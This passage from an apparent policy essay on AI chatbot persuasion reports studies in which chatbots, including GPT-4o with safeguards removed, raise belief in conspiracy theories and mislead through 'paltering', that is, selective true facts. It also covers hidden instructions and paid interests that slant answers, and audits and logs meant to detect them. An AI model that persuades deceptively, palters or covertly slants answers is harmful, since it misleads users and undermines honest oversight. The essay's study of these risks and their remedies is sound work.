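Fan and colleagues tested a longer form of training called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model as it learns to predict words, copy example answers and produce replies that people prefer. The tutorial includes examples of stereotypes and persuasive tactics. The researchers assigned 274 Americans to either LLMimic or a video about the history of AI. Participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without a good cause, or recommended hotels, some presented as "Featured".

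People who took the LLMimic tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who watched the video. If half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would be. The estimate is imprecise. In the analysis that accounted for the type of request, the confidence interval ran from a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds.

The hotel task is the closest to incidental influence, because the chatbot steered people through how it presented the options. Fewer people chose the promoted hotel after the LLMimic tutorial, but with only about 45 people in each of the six groups, the study can't establish the effect for hotels alone. People who had taken the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more ethical than people who hadn't, so they did not simply become more suspicious of it. Fewer of them gave to the charity, too, which suggests that training may reduce the influence of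 worthwhile requests as well as harmful ones.

### Why a truth rule is only a partial remedy

Governments or companies could also require chatbots to make only accurate claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in one of the four experiments they report in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The experiments involved 3,996 Americans in total, who named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to a model that argued for or against it.

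| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points out of 100) | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The instruction cut the model's ability to promote conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds, without reliably weakening its arguments against them. When the model argued for a theory, the share of its claims that an automated fact-checker rated as clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not try to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

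But it still made people believe the theories more. Most of its claims had been accurate even without the instruction, and it could mislead by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. For example, an official might really have met a company director the day before a contract was awarded, but a chatbot that mentions only the meeting could imply a bribe.

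The truth rule probably worked as well as it did because 91% of the theories were false, so the model had little good evidence for them. In a dispute over a road charge, though, a chatbot could argue either side truthfully by mentioning only the fall in traffic or only the cost to low-paid commuters. This may help explain why, in the 2025 study of 19 models, telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive on political issues.

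A stricter rule could require the overall impression to be accurate, as EU consumer law sometimes does. But a regulator would then have to decide which facts a fair answer must include, and on a political question that decision could itself be partisan.

### Audits, instruction logs and separate adverts

An audit can avoid some of this difficulty by looking for changes in a chatbot's responses. Suppose a chatbot normally mentions a basic income in 1% of budgeting conversations, and a hidden instruction raises this to 3.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor would need about 580 test conversations before the change and 580 after. Covering 50 political topics with five kinds of simulated user would take about 145,000 conversations per round, and more if the auditor used a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

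This is feasible, since the audit of the 2026 Swedish election analysed slightly more responses than that. Judging the answers is harder than generating them. An audit that looks only for changes would miss a slant that had been there from the start, so someone would still have to define balance. People on both sides of an issue could rate the answers, though they may agree only on bland ones. Real conversations would give auditors better evidence than simulated ones, but access to them would create a privacy problem.

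Companies could also keep a log of every change to a chatbot's standing instructions, recording who made it, who approved it and when. A log would be cheap and would not require anyone to define neutrality. Publishing the instructions in full, as xAI promised after the Grok incident, could help people get around safeguards, so a regulator might inspect the log in private instead. But a company could also slant the chatbot's answers by retraining the model or choosing what it retrieves from the web. A useful log would have to cover those changes too, which are much harder to interpret than a written instruction.

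The most promising rule for commercial influence is to keep payment from affecting a chatbot's answers. In the book trial, the chatbot's persuasive descriptions strongly affected people's choices, while "Sponsored" labels had no reliable effect. A ban on paid persuasion inside answers would therefore address the main cause, which a label leaves in place. OpenAI already promises to keep payment from affecting answers, and auditors could test this by comparing answers before and after a company starts advertising. The rule would have to cover sales commissions and the chatbot company's own products, and it would not stop sellers from writing web pages for chatbots to find.

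Any of these rules could discourage useful advice if regulators apply them too broadly. A person asking how to live on less pay may want to hear about a government benefit they can claim, but a company that fears being accused of bias might have its chatbot leave this out. Requiring companies to disclose political instructions and paid interests would be less likely to discourage such advice than policing every mention of a policy. But it would not reveal latent bias, because there would be no instruction or payment to disclose.
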